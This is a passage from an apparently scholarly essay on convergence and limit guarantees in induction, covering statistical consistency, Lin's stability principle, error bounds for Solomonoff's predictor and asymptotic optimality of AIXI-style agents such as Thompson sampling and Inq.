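Statisticians have their own standard for how a method behaves in the limit, called consistency. An estimator is consistent if its estimates become ever more likely to be close to the true value as the sample grows. According to Lin, frequentist statisticians, who interpret probabilities as physical chances rather than degrees of belief, generally treat consistency as a minimum requirement for a method.

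Lucien Le Cam, who developed much of the modern theory of large samples, wrote in a 1986 book that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". He added that they can only suggest procedures, which someone must then check on the case at hand. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes the passage and illustrates it with an estimator that equals 42 for every sample smaller than 10^10. For larger samples it equals the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. Under the usual theory, this estimator and ordinary maximum likelihood are equivalent.

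Le Cam tried to state his results so that they could eventually become approximations with explicit error bounds, but the bounds he could obtain were often too crude to use. Geyer's alternative is to check by simulation whether a sample is large enough for the approximation, which no theorem about infinite samples can show. One fits a model to the data, generates many artificial data sets of the same size from it, and sees how the estimator behaves on them. Geyer did this for a genetic model of an inherited trait. With 500 individuals, the standard large-sample approximation was biased and needed a correction. With 2,000, the bias disappeared and simulation could not improve on the approximation.

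Simulation also has a gap, because it starts from the fitted model rather than the true one. Geyer acknowledges that the usual justification for the technique is itself a limit theorem. Simulating from many nearby models as well can narrow the gap if the true model is among them. Geyer also points to a condition that does not involve a growing sample. If the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the data is close to a quadratic function of the unknown parameters, with nearly constant curvature, then the errors of maximum likelihood approximately follow a bell curve. An analyst can check this condition for the model and data at hand. Given Le Cam's remark, then, limit theory has a real but modest use, which is to help analysts decide what to try and what to check.

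### Demanding the strongest guarantee a problem allows

Kevin Kelly, in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), and Hanti Lin defend a more ambitious role for limit standards. They accept that convergence alone rules out too few methods, and conclude that we should ask for more whenever possible. In Lin's version, a method is justified only if it achieves the strongest mode of convergence its problem allows. Lin traces the idea to work Hilary Putnam published in 1965, two years after his argument against universal computable predictors.

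Lin's main example is the raven problem from the previous section. No method converges uniformly on this problem, but the inductive method, which answers "yes" until a non-black raven appears, converges pointwise. The same is true of a perverse method that answers "no" after the tenth black raven and otherwise agrees with the inductive method. Lin separates the two by adding a requirement called stability, which means that once a method gives the true answer, it keeps giving it.

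The inductive method is stable. If all ravens are black, it answers "yes" throughout, and if not, it gives the true answer from the first non-black raven onwards. No convergent and stable method ever answers "no" while all the ravens so far have been black. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a method answers "no" after n black ravens.
2. All ravens might be black, so to converge in that case the method must switch to "yes" after some larger number n′ of black ravens.
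3. But the first non-black raven might be number n′ + 1. In that case "no" was true all along, and the method abandoned it at n′.

A requirement on the whole course of inquiry therefore rules out certain answers today, which is a direct reply to Carnap. The reply is incomplete, though, because a method can suspend judgment for the first 10^100 ravens, then follow the inductive method, and still be both convergent and stable.

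Oliver Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* (1999) also compares speed, rejecting a method if another converges at least as early in every possible case and earlier in some. This excludes the method that waits, because the inductive method converges sooner if all ravens are black and no later otherwise. Speed alone would not exclude the perverse method, which is right sooner if the eleventh raven is the first that is not black. Stability and speed together leave only the inductive method. Neither requirement limits how many observations a method may need, and even the inductive method can be wrong until the first non-black raven appears, however long that takes.

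Much depends on which modes of convergence count as better. Someone who sees no merit in holding on to a lucky guess has no reason to demand stability, and Lin's principle takes effect only once there is a ranking of modes. The strongest achievable mode also varies with the problem. In *Unified Inductive Logic* (2024), Lin compares the raven problem with two questions about a coin whose tosses are independent and whose bias never changes:

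| Question | Strongest achievable of three modes |
|---|---|
| Are all ravens black? | Eventually giving exactly the true answer |
| Is the coin fair? | A high chance of giving exactly the true answer |
| What is the coin's bias? | A high chance of being close to the true answer |

A fair coin and a biased one can produce the same infinite sequence of tosses, so no method is guaranteed to tell them apart eventually. For the third question, there are more possible biases than finite records of tosses, so no method can give every bias as an answer. Lin uses these results to explain why statisticians settle for consistency and learning theorists do not.

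The principle can also restrict a Bayesian's prior, sometimes severely. In earlier work, Lin dropped the assumption that any non-black raven will turn up, so one might stay hidden forever. No method can be right both in a world with such a raven and in one where all ravens are black, because the two produce the same data. Lin therefore asks only that a method converge stably in almost all worlds, in a topological sense, and that no other method do so in all the same worlds and more. To meet this standard, a Bayesian who sees only black ravens must approach certainty that all ravens are black. But no observation changes the relative probability of two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose that every observation is of a raven, and that a prior makes the all-black world three times as probable as the world with a hidden white raven. The probability that all ravens are black then approaches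 0.75 instead of 1. In this case, a Bayesian can meet Lin's standard only by giving the world with the hidden raven a prior probability of 0.

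## A finite total of errors with no timetable: Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor is a Bayesian whose prior gives every computable source some weight, so it inherits the convergence theorems of the previous section. It also has a much stronger guarantee, which holds from the first bit onwards. Its total error is finite, with an upper limit set by the length of a program that computes the source. This limits the amount of error but not when the errors occur, so the complaint that Solomonoff induction comes with no bounds is only partly right.

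### From dominance to a cap on errors

Let μ be the computable measure that produces the data, and let K be the length in bits of its shortest program. By dominance, every string x satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2^−K · μ(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides, as in the regret bound for mixtures, shows that the predictor's total log loss never exceeds that of someone who knew the source all along by more than K bits. (For Solomonoff's coin-flip definition of M, the inequality needs an extra constant factor, which adds a fixed number of bits to K.)

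The bound on log loss also limits the errors in the probabilities themselves. Before each bit, the expected amount by which the predictor's loss will exceed the source's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their two predictions, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The expected total of these divergences over the infinite sequence is at most K bits. By a standard inequality, the squared difference between two probabilities is at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, times their divergence in bits, so the expected total of the squared errors is at most about 0.35K. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) credit this bound to Solomonoff in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*.

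For a source with a 100-bit program, the expected total is at most 35, and the expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by more than 0.1 is below 3,500. On an unlucky run of data the total can exceed its expected value, but rarely by much. Hutter and Muchnik used a related measure of error whose expected total is at most 0.69K, and proved that the chance of the total exceeding this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For the 100-bit source, the bound is about 69, and the chance of a total above 90 is less than 1 in 20,000.

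The argument is shorter still when the sequence involves no randomness. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the sequence. Coin flips produce that program with probability 2^−100, so M(x) is at least 2^−100 for every initial stretch x. But M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each correct bit. Each step at which the correct bit got a probability of one half or less at least halves this product. After 101 such steps, M(x) would be below 2^−100, which is impossible, so there can be at most 100. The same calculation allows at most 657 steps at which the correct bit got a probability of 0.9 or less.

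Not every method in the area has bounds this useful. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter examined a variant that uses only the single shortest program instead of the sum over all programs. For a sequence with a 500-bit description, his bound on the value this variant gives to wrong bits allows the worst possible error at each of the first 2^500 steps. Hutter called convergence of that kind "of pure academic interest". On the same sequence, Solomonoff's predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most about 500 times.

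### Why the bound has no dates

Like any total error bound, this one leaves the timing of the errors open. One might hope to calculate a safe date from the length of the program alone. There are only finitely many programs of at most k bits, and on each sequence that one of them prints, the predictor eventually stops giving correct bits a probability of one half or less. So for every k there is a step after which this never happens again on any of those sequences. No program can calculate such a step for every k, by the following argument:

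1. Suppose that a program could calculate a safe step g(k), and that g(k) is at least k. (If it is smaller, use k instead.)
2. Consider the sequence of g(k) zeros followed by 1s forever. To print it, a program needs only the method for calculating g and the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits to write down. For large k, the whole program is shorter than k bits.
3. After g(k) zeros, the predictor gives another 0 a high probability, because it learns the sequence of endless 0s. The next bit is a 1, so the predictor makes a large error just after the supposedly safe step.

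The argument assumes only that the predictor learns to predict endless 0s, so it applies to any method that does. The missing timetable therefore comes from the problem, and it would be unfair to count it against Solomonoff's solution in particular.

Defenders often describe the convergence as fast. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that on a computable sequence the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, and conclude that convergence is fast in practice if the sequence is not too complex. The 1/t result is weak evidence for this, because it also holds for the late starter, which errs at each of its first 10^100 steps and never again. The conclusion depends on the condition about complexity. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* sets a similar condition, calling convergence rapid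 if the bound on the total "is of reasonable size". A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen typed characters. For a source that needs a billion bits to describe, the bound allows several hundred million units of error.

### A total error that is a random number

The most detailed results on timing are Miyabe's from October 2025, which concern computable predictors. No computable predictor dominates all the others, but some dominate more predictors than others do. Miyabe calls predictor A more general than predictor B if A dominates B. This holds exactly when, for some constant c, A's expected total error (measured by KL divergence) is at most B's plus c on every source.

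Miyabe's main theorem is that, for any computable source, every sufficiently general computable predictor has an expected total error that is finite and Martin-Löf random. A predictor is sufficiently general here if it dominates a certain other predictor. A number is Martin-Löf random if its binary digits pass every effective test for randomness or, equivalently, if no program much shorter than n bits can print its first n digits. The standard example is Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal computer eventually halts when coin flips supply its program.

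If the total is random, no program can compute a timetable for the errors. The total can be approached from below by adding up the expected errors step by step. If a program could also calculate, for each n, a step after which the remaining errors add up to less than 2^−n, then adding up the errors until that step would give roughly the first n binary digits of the total. But this procedure needs only n as input, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the digits of a random number can't be compressed that far.

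All sufficiently general predictors also converge at the same speed up to a constant factor, so a cleverer design can improve the speed only by such a factor. Miyabe shows this by applying a theorem by Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye about random numbers of this kind. If two such predictors run on the same source, the ratio of the errors they have still to make after step n approaches a fixed positive number as n grows. The theorem also applies to a single predictor at two different times. The error remaining after step 2^n, divided by the error remaining after step n, approaches 1, so for large n, continuing from step n to step 2^n removes almost none of the remaining error.

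### Large errors at simple steps

For computable sequences, Miyabe also shows which steps have the larger errors. Let K^h(n) be the length of the shortest program that prints the number n within a time limit h. Then the error at step n is about

2^−K^h(n)

up to a constant factor. More exactly, for every computable time limit h, the errors of every sufficiently general predictor are at least a constant times this quantity. In the other direction, for each such predictor there is some time limit for which its errors are at most a constant times this quantity.

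A short program can print the number 2^1000, because "2 to the power 1000" is a complete description of it. If the program takes 40 bits, the error at step 2^1000 is on the order of 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. Most numbers of that size have no such short description. There are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so they can print fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 2^1000. At a typical step of that size, the description takes about a thousand bits and the error is on the order of 2^−1000, or 10^−301. Larger errors still occur at later steps. The number 2^(2^1000) takes only a few more bits to describe than 2^1000, so the error at that step is hardly smaller than at step 2^1000.

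The upper bound holds because the errors add up to a finite amount. One can therefore use them to build a code in which each step n gets a codeword of about log₂(1/e_n) bits, where e_n is the error at that step. The codeword describes the step and is short when the error is large, so large errors can occur only at steps that are easy to describe.

The lower bound shows why generality itself makes the predictor slow. A simplified version of Miyabe's construction uses the halting problem again. Suppose the true sequence is all 0s. For each program i, let hypothesis i be the sequence that has a 1 at the step when program i halts and 0s everywhere else. If program i never halts, hypothesis i is the true sequence. A mixture that gives hypothesis i weight 2^−i is computable, because its prediction for step n depends only on which programs halt within n steps.

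Any predictor that dominates this mixture must give a 1 a probability of at least a fixed fraction of 2^−i at the step where program i halts. The next bit is a 0, so all of that probability is error. These errors have no computable rate, for the same reason that the halting predictor's errors have none. A predictor that always gives 0 probability 1 makes no errors on this sequence, but it can't learn any of the others. A general predictor must give some probability to a break in the pattern at every step, and more at steps that are easier to describe.

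Narrowing the class of sources does not necessarily give a computable rate. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) considers primitive recursive predictors, which are programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. This class is very large, and its members can be combined computably, unlike those of the class of all computable predictors. But finding bit n of hypothesis i takes only n steps of simulation, so all the hypotheses in the construction above belong to this class. A mixture that includes them with computable weights is computable but still has no computable rate.

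"More slowly than any computable function" describes only the size of the errors at a sparse set of special steps, and in the example even those errors are about one in a trillion. If the harm is proportional to the size of the error, nobody would notice errors this small. However, the constant factors could be large, and Miyabe's theorems do not bound them. A few errors can also ruin an agent that has to act on its predictions.

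### Solomonoff's own mixture

Miyabe's theorems do not cover Solomonoff's mixture M, because M is not computable. M has no time limit, but it does not converge any faster. On endless 0s, Hutter and Muchnik give the probability that M assigns to a first 1 at step n as 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the ordinary description length of n, with no time limit. M gives an unbroken run of 0s a probability that never drops below some positive constant, so its error at step n is also about 2^−K(n). The step at which a program halts still has a short description, which consists of the program and an instruction to count its steps, so these errors have no computable rate either. The convergence is slow because of the range of hypotheses in the mixture, not because M is uncomputable.

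*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves an upper bound for other computable sequences. If the shortest program for the sequence has k bits, M's error at step n is at most a constant times 2^(2k − K(n)). With k = 100, the bound is about 2^−800 at a typical step near 2^1000, but at step 2^1000 itself it is greater than 1 and so excludes nothing. For this k, the bound restricts the predictor only at steps whose shortest descriptions take more than about 200 bits. As in Miyabe's result, large errors are possible only where the step number is simple.

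### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Solomonoff's convergence theorem for random data holds with probability 1, so it allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik proved that an exception need not be atypical of its source, as the sequence with 0s at the powers of 2 in the previous section is. For some version of Solomonoff's mixture, there is a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, yet the predictions on it do not converge to one half.

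They build the sequence, called α, one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if M gives probability at most 2^−n to the string so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. So M never gives the first n bits of α a probability above 2^−n, the probability a fair coin gives them, and this is enough to make α random. No program can print α, but a program can approach it through sequences that come before it in dictionary order.

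The next ingredient is a hypothesis ν that spreads the fair coin's probability over the sequences that come before α in dictionary order and gives nothing to those that come after it. When the next bit of α is a 0, any sequence that agrees with α so far but has a 1 at this point comes after α, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1. Mixing eight parts of ν with one part of an ordinary Solomonoff mixture produces a new mixture that dominates everything the ordinary one does, so it is an equally legitimate version of Solomonoff's predictor. But at about a quarter of all steps, forever, the next two bits of α are 0 and 1, and the new mixture then gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3.

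A fair coin produces α with probability 0, so the example does not contradict Solomonoff's theorem, but it shows that dominance alone does not guarantee convergence on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other version of the mixture avoids the problem. They constructed a predictor that converges on every random sequence of every computable source, but it is not fully dominant, and they could not establish any speed for one part of its convergence. In *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, Milovanov (2020) proposed a different method that keeps the expected total of squared errors bounded, as Solomonoff's does, and also keeps the actual total finite along every Martin-Löf random sequence.

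### The choice of universal computer

Every bound so far depends on K. Switching to a different universal computer can change K by up to a constant c, roughly the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other, so the cap on total error changes by at most c bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds asymptotically "even for terrible choices" of the computer.

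How terrible the choice can be is easy to work out. Let U be an ordinary universal computer, and build a new one as follows. It reads the first c bits of its program. If they are all 0, it runs the rest of the program as U would. Otherwise it copies the rest of the program to its output. The new computer is universal, because any program for U works on it after c extra 0s. When coin flips supply the program, the output is almost always just more coin flips, so the new mixture is

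M′(x) = (1 − 2^−c) · 2^−n + 2^−c · M(x)

where n is the length of x. On a sequence of 1s, this predictor gives the next 1 a probability close to one half for about the first c steps, until the weight of the coin hypothesis has fallen to 2^−c. If c is 10^100, it behaves like a fair coin for longer than anyone could watch. It is nevertheless a genuine Solomonoff predictor, with dominance, convergence on every computable source and a finite total error.

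So the limit guarantees alone can't distinguish a good Solomonoff predictor from one that is useless in practice. The total error bound can distinguish them, once someone fixes a computer as the standard and works out c. On the new computer, the shortest program for endless 1s is about 10^100 bits longer than on U, so the cap on errors is correspondingly higher. For two ordinary programming languages, c is modest, about the length of an interpreter for one written in the other, but the mathematics doesn't single out ordinary languages as the standard.

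Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the difficulty with two kinds of computer, one "natural" and one "gruesome". Endless 0s have a shorter program than ten 0s followed by endless 1s on the natural computer, but a longer one on the gruesome computer. After ten 0s, predictors based on the two computers can therefore disagree about what comes next. Calling one computer more natural than the other is the judgement that the theory was supposed to replace.

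Defenders reply that the disagreement is temporary. Any two Solomonoff mixtures dominate each other, so each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, people who use them will eventually agree with probability 1. (Hutter and Muchnik's sequence α is an exception of probability 0, on which at least one of the two mixtures in their construction goes wrong forever.) This reply shares the theorem's weakness, since it gives no date for the agreement. Neth accepts the reply for the sake of argument and asks whether it is compatible with the standard reply to a different objection.

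### Approximations that may never agree

The other objection is that nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictor. The standard reply is that people can compute approximations, for example by limiting the length and running time of the programs in the mixture, and treat the ideal as a "gold standard", as Solomonoff called it in 1997. Neth argues that the two replies cannot be used together. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the premise and conclusion of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem may both fail.

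Suppose that one approximation gives probability 1 to the data being fair coin flips, while the other gives probability 1/2 to coin flips and 1/2 to endless 0s. If the data are endless 0s, the second approximation's probability for endless 0s approaches 1, while the first gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 forever. A theorem of Nielsen and Stewart generalizes this example. If one prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, it gives a positive probability to polarization, meaning that the two priors move towards complete disagreement about some event as they are updated on the same data.

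One could accept only approximations that give probability 0 to the same events. But then they would all exclude some computable sequence in advance, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions. One could also say that one's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. But Neth doubts that any physical agent can have uncomputable probabilities, since it can plausibly represent and act on only computable ones.

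The dilemma is sound, but it shows only that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, not that they usually disagree. If two approximations are Bayesian mixtures that both include the source producing the data, their predictions converge with probability 1 to that source's, and therefore to each other's. They can disagree permanently only if at least one of them omits the true source. Omitting possible sources is a serious limitation, but every other computable method of prediction shares it.

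Sterkenburg's assessment from March 2026 is harsher. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal computer and set limits on length and running time so that the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The claim that machine learning is gradually approximating Solomonoff induction would therefore be true whatever methods the field used. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to examine the assumptions a method inevitably makes and ask which data they suit.

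A defender can answer that closeness to one fixed Solomonoff mixture is not an empty notion, and that it has measurable consequences. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, provide the theorems. They suppose that a predictor's expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture, is within η bits of the best possible. (Training a language model on text from many sources aims at a low loss of this kind.) Such a predictor still has a finite total of squared errors on every computable source. If the source has description length K, the total is at most of the order of

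K + η · 2^K

The second term is alarming, and Li and Teng prove that it is unavoidable. Suppose the mixture gives the opening of some sequence a probability of only 2^−100, and we alter the predictor to give probability one half to each of the next N bits of that sequence. This adds at most N · 2^−100 to the expected loss, because data from the mixture so rarely begin that way. With an allowance of η = 0.001 bits, N can be more than 10^27. A predictor can therefore be almost perfect on average over data from the mixture and still do no better than chance for that many steps on one particular sequence.

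The extra error is much smaller when averaged over sources with the mixture's own weights. On this average, the approximation adds at most 0.69η to the expected total of squared errors, which is less than 0.001 in this example. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps to explain why trained models can score well on broad benchmarks and do badly on rare tasks. They also derive a remedy for tasks that matter. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from a chosen family of sources, the extra error on that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was originally.

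These theorems answer part of Sterkenburg's complaint, since they relate the quality of an approximation to its errors over a finite stretch, but they do not recover the universal guarantee. If a computable predictor stayed within any finite η of Solomonoff's mixture forever, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence and it would converge on all of them, which Putnam's argument rules out. The gap η must therefore grow without limit as the sequence gets longer, for every computable predictor, so the theorems are useful only up to a chosen length. The errors also depend on the choice of universal computer. If a predictor is trained on the mixture for one computer and its errors are averaged with the weights of another, Li and Teng's bound on the extra error is of the order of c + 4^c · η, where c is the constant for switching between the two. When c is 50 bits, the factor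 4^c is about 10^30.

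## Optimality in the limit for agents that act: AIXI and its variants

AIXI models the world with the same kind of mixture as Solomonoff's predictor, and the same cap on total error applies, but only to predictions about what AIXI actually experiences. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, when a Bayesian agent follows a policy (a rule for choosing actions), its estimate of the reward that policy will bring approaches the true value with probability 1. But the agent may never find out what a different policy would have earned.

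### Accurate predictions and little reward

Suppose an agent faces a keypad with a six-digit code. At each step it enters one code and receives a reward of 1 if the code is right and 0 if not. If it starts out considering all million codes equally likely, its total log loss in predicting the rewards is at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Yet it may have to enter 999,999 wrong codes before it knows the right one, because it almost always expects to fail and so each failure adds very little to its prediction error. If 000000 is wrong, an agent that enters it forever will predict every result after the first perfectly but never earn a reward.

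An agent sees only the result of the action it took, and a mistake can alter every reward that follows. A predictor has neither problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted and its mistakes don't change the data.

The standard example of an irreversible mistake has two doors. In environment A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to 0 forever. In environment B, the doors are swapped. The agent opens one door at the first step and can never go back.

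An agent's regret after m steps is the highest expected total reward any policy could have earned in those steps, minus the agent's own expected total. If an agent opens the left door with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)m in environment A and pm in environment B. These add up to m, so the regret is at least m/2 in one of the environments. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by m approaches 0, which means that the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible average approaches 0. No agent can achieve this in both A and B. Both are computable, so no agent has sublinear regret in every computable environment.

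Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence before it chooses. Prediction is trivial in this example, since a predictor that gives the two environments equal probability loses 1 bit on the first reward and nothing afterwards. The agent, however, may lose 1 unit of reward at every step.

### Measuring from where the agent stands

Low regret can't be guaranteed in general, so theorists have tried other standards. In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments. When two policies first choose different actions, there is, for either action, a computable environment that rewards it forever and never rewards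 the other. Each policy therefore does worse than the other in some environment.

Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard. Let V*_t be the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from the agent's situation at step t, and let V_t be what the agent's own policy will achieve. Both values use the agent's discount and lie between 0 and 1. The gap V*_t − V_t is the share of future reward that the agent is missing. Three forms of the standard matter here:

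| Asymptotic optimality | What must approach 0 in every environment in the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | the gap, with probability 1 |
| Weak | the average of the gap over the first t steps, with probability 1 |
| In mean | the expected value of the gap |

The strong form implies the other two. The weak form allows bad stretches to recur forever if the share of time they take up approaches zero, and the form in mean allows them if the probability of being in one approaches zero. Neither of these implies the other.

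The theorems also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Its effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discounted weight. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the horizon for ε = 0.01 is always 459 steps. Under some other discounts, the horizon grows as the agent gets older.

### AIXI settles for good enough

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. For every choice of AIXI's prior, there is a computable environment in which the gap equals 1/2 at every step from some point on, so AIXI fails all three versions of asymptotic optimality.

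The proof starts with an agent that has two buttons. In one environment, which we can call steady, each press of the left button gives a reward of 1/2. Pressing the right button at step t starts a stretch without reward that lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discounted future remains.

1. Suppose that AIXI presses the right button infinitely often in the steady environment. Whenever it does, its true expected future reward is at most 1/t, which approaches 0.
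2. AIXI's estimate of its own future reward approaches the truth, so the estimate at those steps also approaches 0.
3. No observation ever contradicts the steady environment, so its weight in the mixture never falls below its initial weight w. Pressing left forever earns 1/2 there, so AIXI's estimate for pressing left forever is at least w/2.
4. AIXI takes the action with the highest estimate. Once its estimate for pressing right is below w/2, it presses left, which contradicts the assumption in step 1.

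AIXI therefore presses the right button for the last time at some step T. An improved environment is identical up to step T, but after that every press of the right button gives a reward of 1. AIXI's experience is the same as before, so it keeps pressing left and gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". It does not involve a trap, since the right button stays available throughout.

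Whether this is a defect is debatable. An agent can rule out such improvements only by repeatedly trying the right button, and every attempt loses some reward. AIXI stops when it expects further attempts to lose more reward than they gain.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, describe a problem in which an agent can earn more for a long time by not exploring. The agent chooses repeatedly among 1,001 slot-machine arms. Arm 1 always pays 0.99, one of the other arms always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with a short enough horizon pulls arm 1 forever, so over 1,000 steps it earns 10 less than the maximum. An agent that searches for the best arm is asymptotically optimal, which the first agent is not, but it tries about 500 other arms first and loses about 500. It then gains only 0.01 per step on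 the first agent, so it needs about 50,000 steps to catch up.

### A prior that experience never corrects

The good-enough effect occurs with any prior, but with a badly chosen one, AIXI may not explore at all. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for almost any computable policy, even a bad one, some legitimate prior makes AIXI follow it. They called this a dogmatic prior.

Take an ordinary AIXI mixture ξ and a policy π, such as "always press left". For each environment in ξ, construct a punishing copy, which behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the copy gives a reward of 0 from then on. Let ρ be the mixture of all the punishing copies, and define a new mixture

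ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ

where ε is a small number such as 0.001. Every environment in ξ keeps at least a thousandth of its old weight, so ξ′ still dominates every computable environment.

While the agent follows π, ξ and ρ give identical probabilities to everything it sees. No observation can therefore shift any weight from one to the other. At each step, the expected future reward from departing from π is at most

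ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε

because the copies pay nothing and the originals pay at most 1. As long as the agent expects more than 0.001 from following π, it follows π. It could discover its mistake by departing from π once, but its beliefs always make that look like a terrible risk.

For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly, and π guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π averages a reward of 1/3 per bit forever, which is worse than guessing at random.

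The choice of universal computer therefore matters much more for AIXI than for Solomonoff's predictor. On the computer that produces the dogmatic prior, any program for the original computer needs only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up. For ε = 0.001 that is 10 bits. Such a change adds at most 10 bits to a predictor's total log loss, whereas it can fix an agent's behaviour for good. One proposed safeguard is to accept only universal computers that can imitate a standard one with a short program. A limit of 10 bits would be very strict, and this computer meets it. (Imitating it on the standard computer also takes only a short program if π is simple.)

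The result also weakens AIXI's guarantee of the highest average reward under its own weights. For any computable policy, some choice of weights brings its average reward arbitrarily close to that maximum. Conversely, for any fixed scoring weights, some version of AIXI with a different prior scores almost as badly as any agent can. This doesn't prove that a natural-looking prior would produce such behaviour, but it does mean that a theorem about AIXI's success has to assume more about the prior than positive weights.

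### Agents that never stop exploring

Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent, meaning one whose history determines its next action, can achieve the strong form of asymptotic optimality in all computable environments. In the two-button example, a deterministic agent that presses the right button only finitely often misses an improvement that comes after its last press. If it presses the button infinitely often in the steady environment, each press opens a gap of at least some fixed size, so the gap never converges to 0.

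An agent can incur these losses and still be weakly optimal if the attempts are rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It keeps a list of the environments that fit its observations, acts as if the first one were true, and occasionally explores in a burst. Each burst has to last a whole effective horizon to show how much reward a different policy would get. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each burst takes up a fixed share of its life so far, and no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal.

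*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) points out that an agent that explores at random can keep exploring forever while its expected loss from exploring approaches 0. For example, if the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, the expected loss at each step shrinks toward 0, but the agent still explores infinitely often because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

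Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, also uses randomness. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, including classes of random environments. In the improved environment above, pressing left never produces evidence against the improvement, so the agent always has some fixed chance of drawing that environment. Eventually it does, and presses right. If the agent draws an environment that predicts higher rewards than the agent then receives, it corrects its beliefs.

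Committing to each draw prevents Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can leave a button that gives a reward of 1/2 to check whether a better path has opened, which takes two unrewarded steps. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it has committed to the second. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent's value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the best possible. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often, although ever more rarely. The paper left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues later described it as weakly optimal, but the theorem they cite is about optimality in mean.

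The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, was the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Inq considers "expeditions", plans for m steps of exploration that maximize its expected information gain. At each step, the probability that it takes the action a given m-step expedition calls for is at most 1/(m²(m + 1)), and lower if it expects to learn little. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because it chooses at random again at every step, it never commits to finishing an expedition.

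The proof relies on a prior with finite entropy, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information about which environment is the true one. The information it expects from each expedition therefore approaches 0, and so does its probability of exploring. Because Inq always has some chance of starting any expedition it expects to learn from, the expected information can approach 0 only if Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action, including those it rarely takes. The theorem also requires a bounded effective horizon.

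Like Solomonoff's bound, this argument limits a total but not the time involved, and the wait for a given expedition could be very long. For a ten-step expedition, the maximum probability at each step is 1/1,100, so the chance that Inq selects that expedition ten times in a row is at most 1 in 2.6 × 10^30. Other expeditions may call for some of the same actions, so the true wait may be shorter, but the theorem sets no upper limit on it. Cohen and colleagues left regret bounds for Inq to future work.

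### Idle agents and dead agents

Asymptotic optimality is a tail property, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy". An agent that does nothing for 10^100 steps and then acts as Inq would is still strongly optimal. This fits badly with discounting, which makes early rewards matter most. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the first 1,000 steps, which the guarantee ignores, carry more than 99.99% of the total weight.

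Traps are a worse problem, because the standard measures the gap from the agent's current situation. Suppose an agent destroys itself at the first step, after which the reward is 0 whatever happens. The best achievable future reward is then 0 and the agent achieves it, so the gap is 0 at every later step and the agent counts as optimal. Likewise, an agent behind the wrong door in the two-door example counts as optimal forever.

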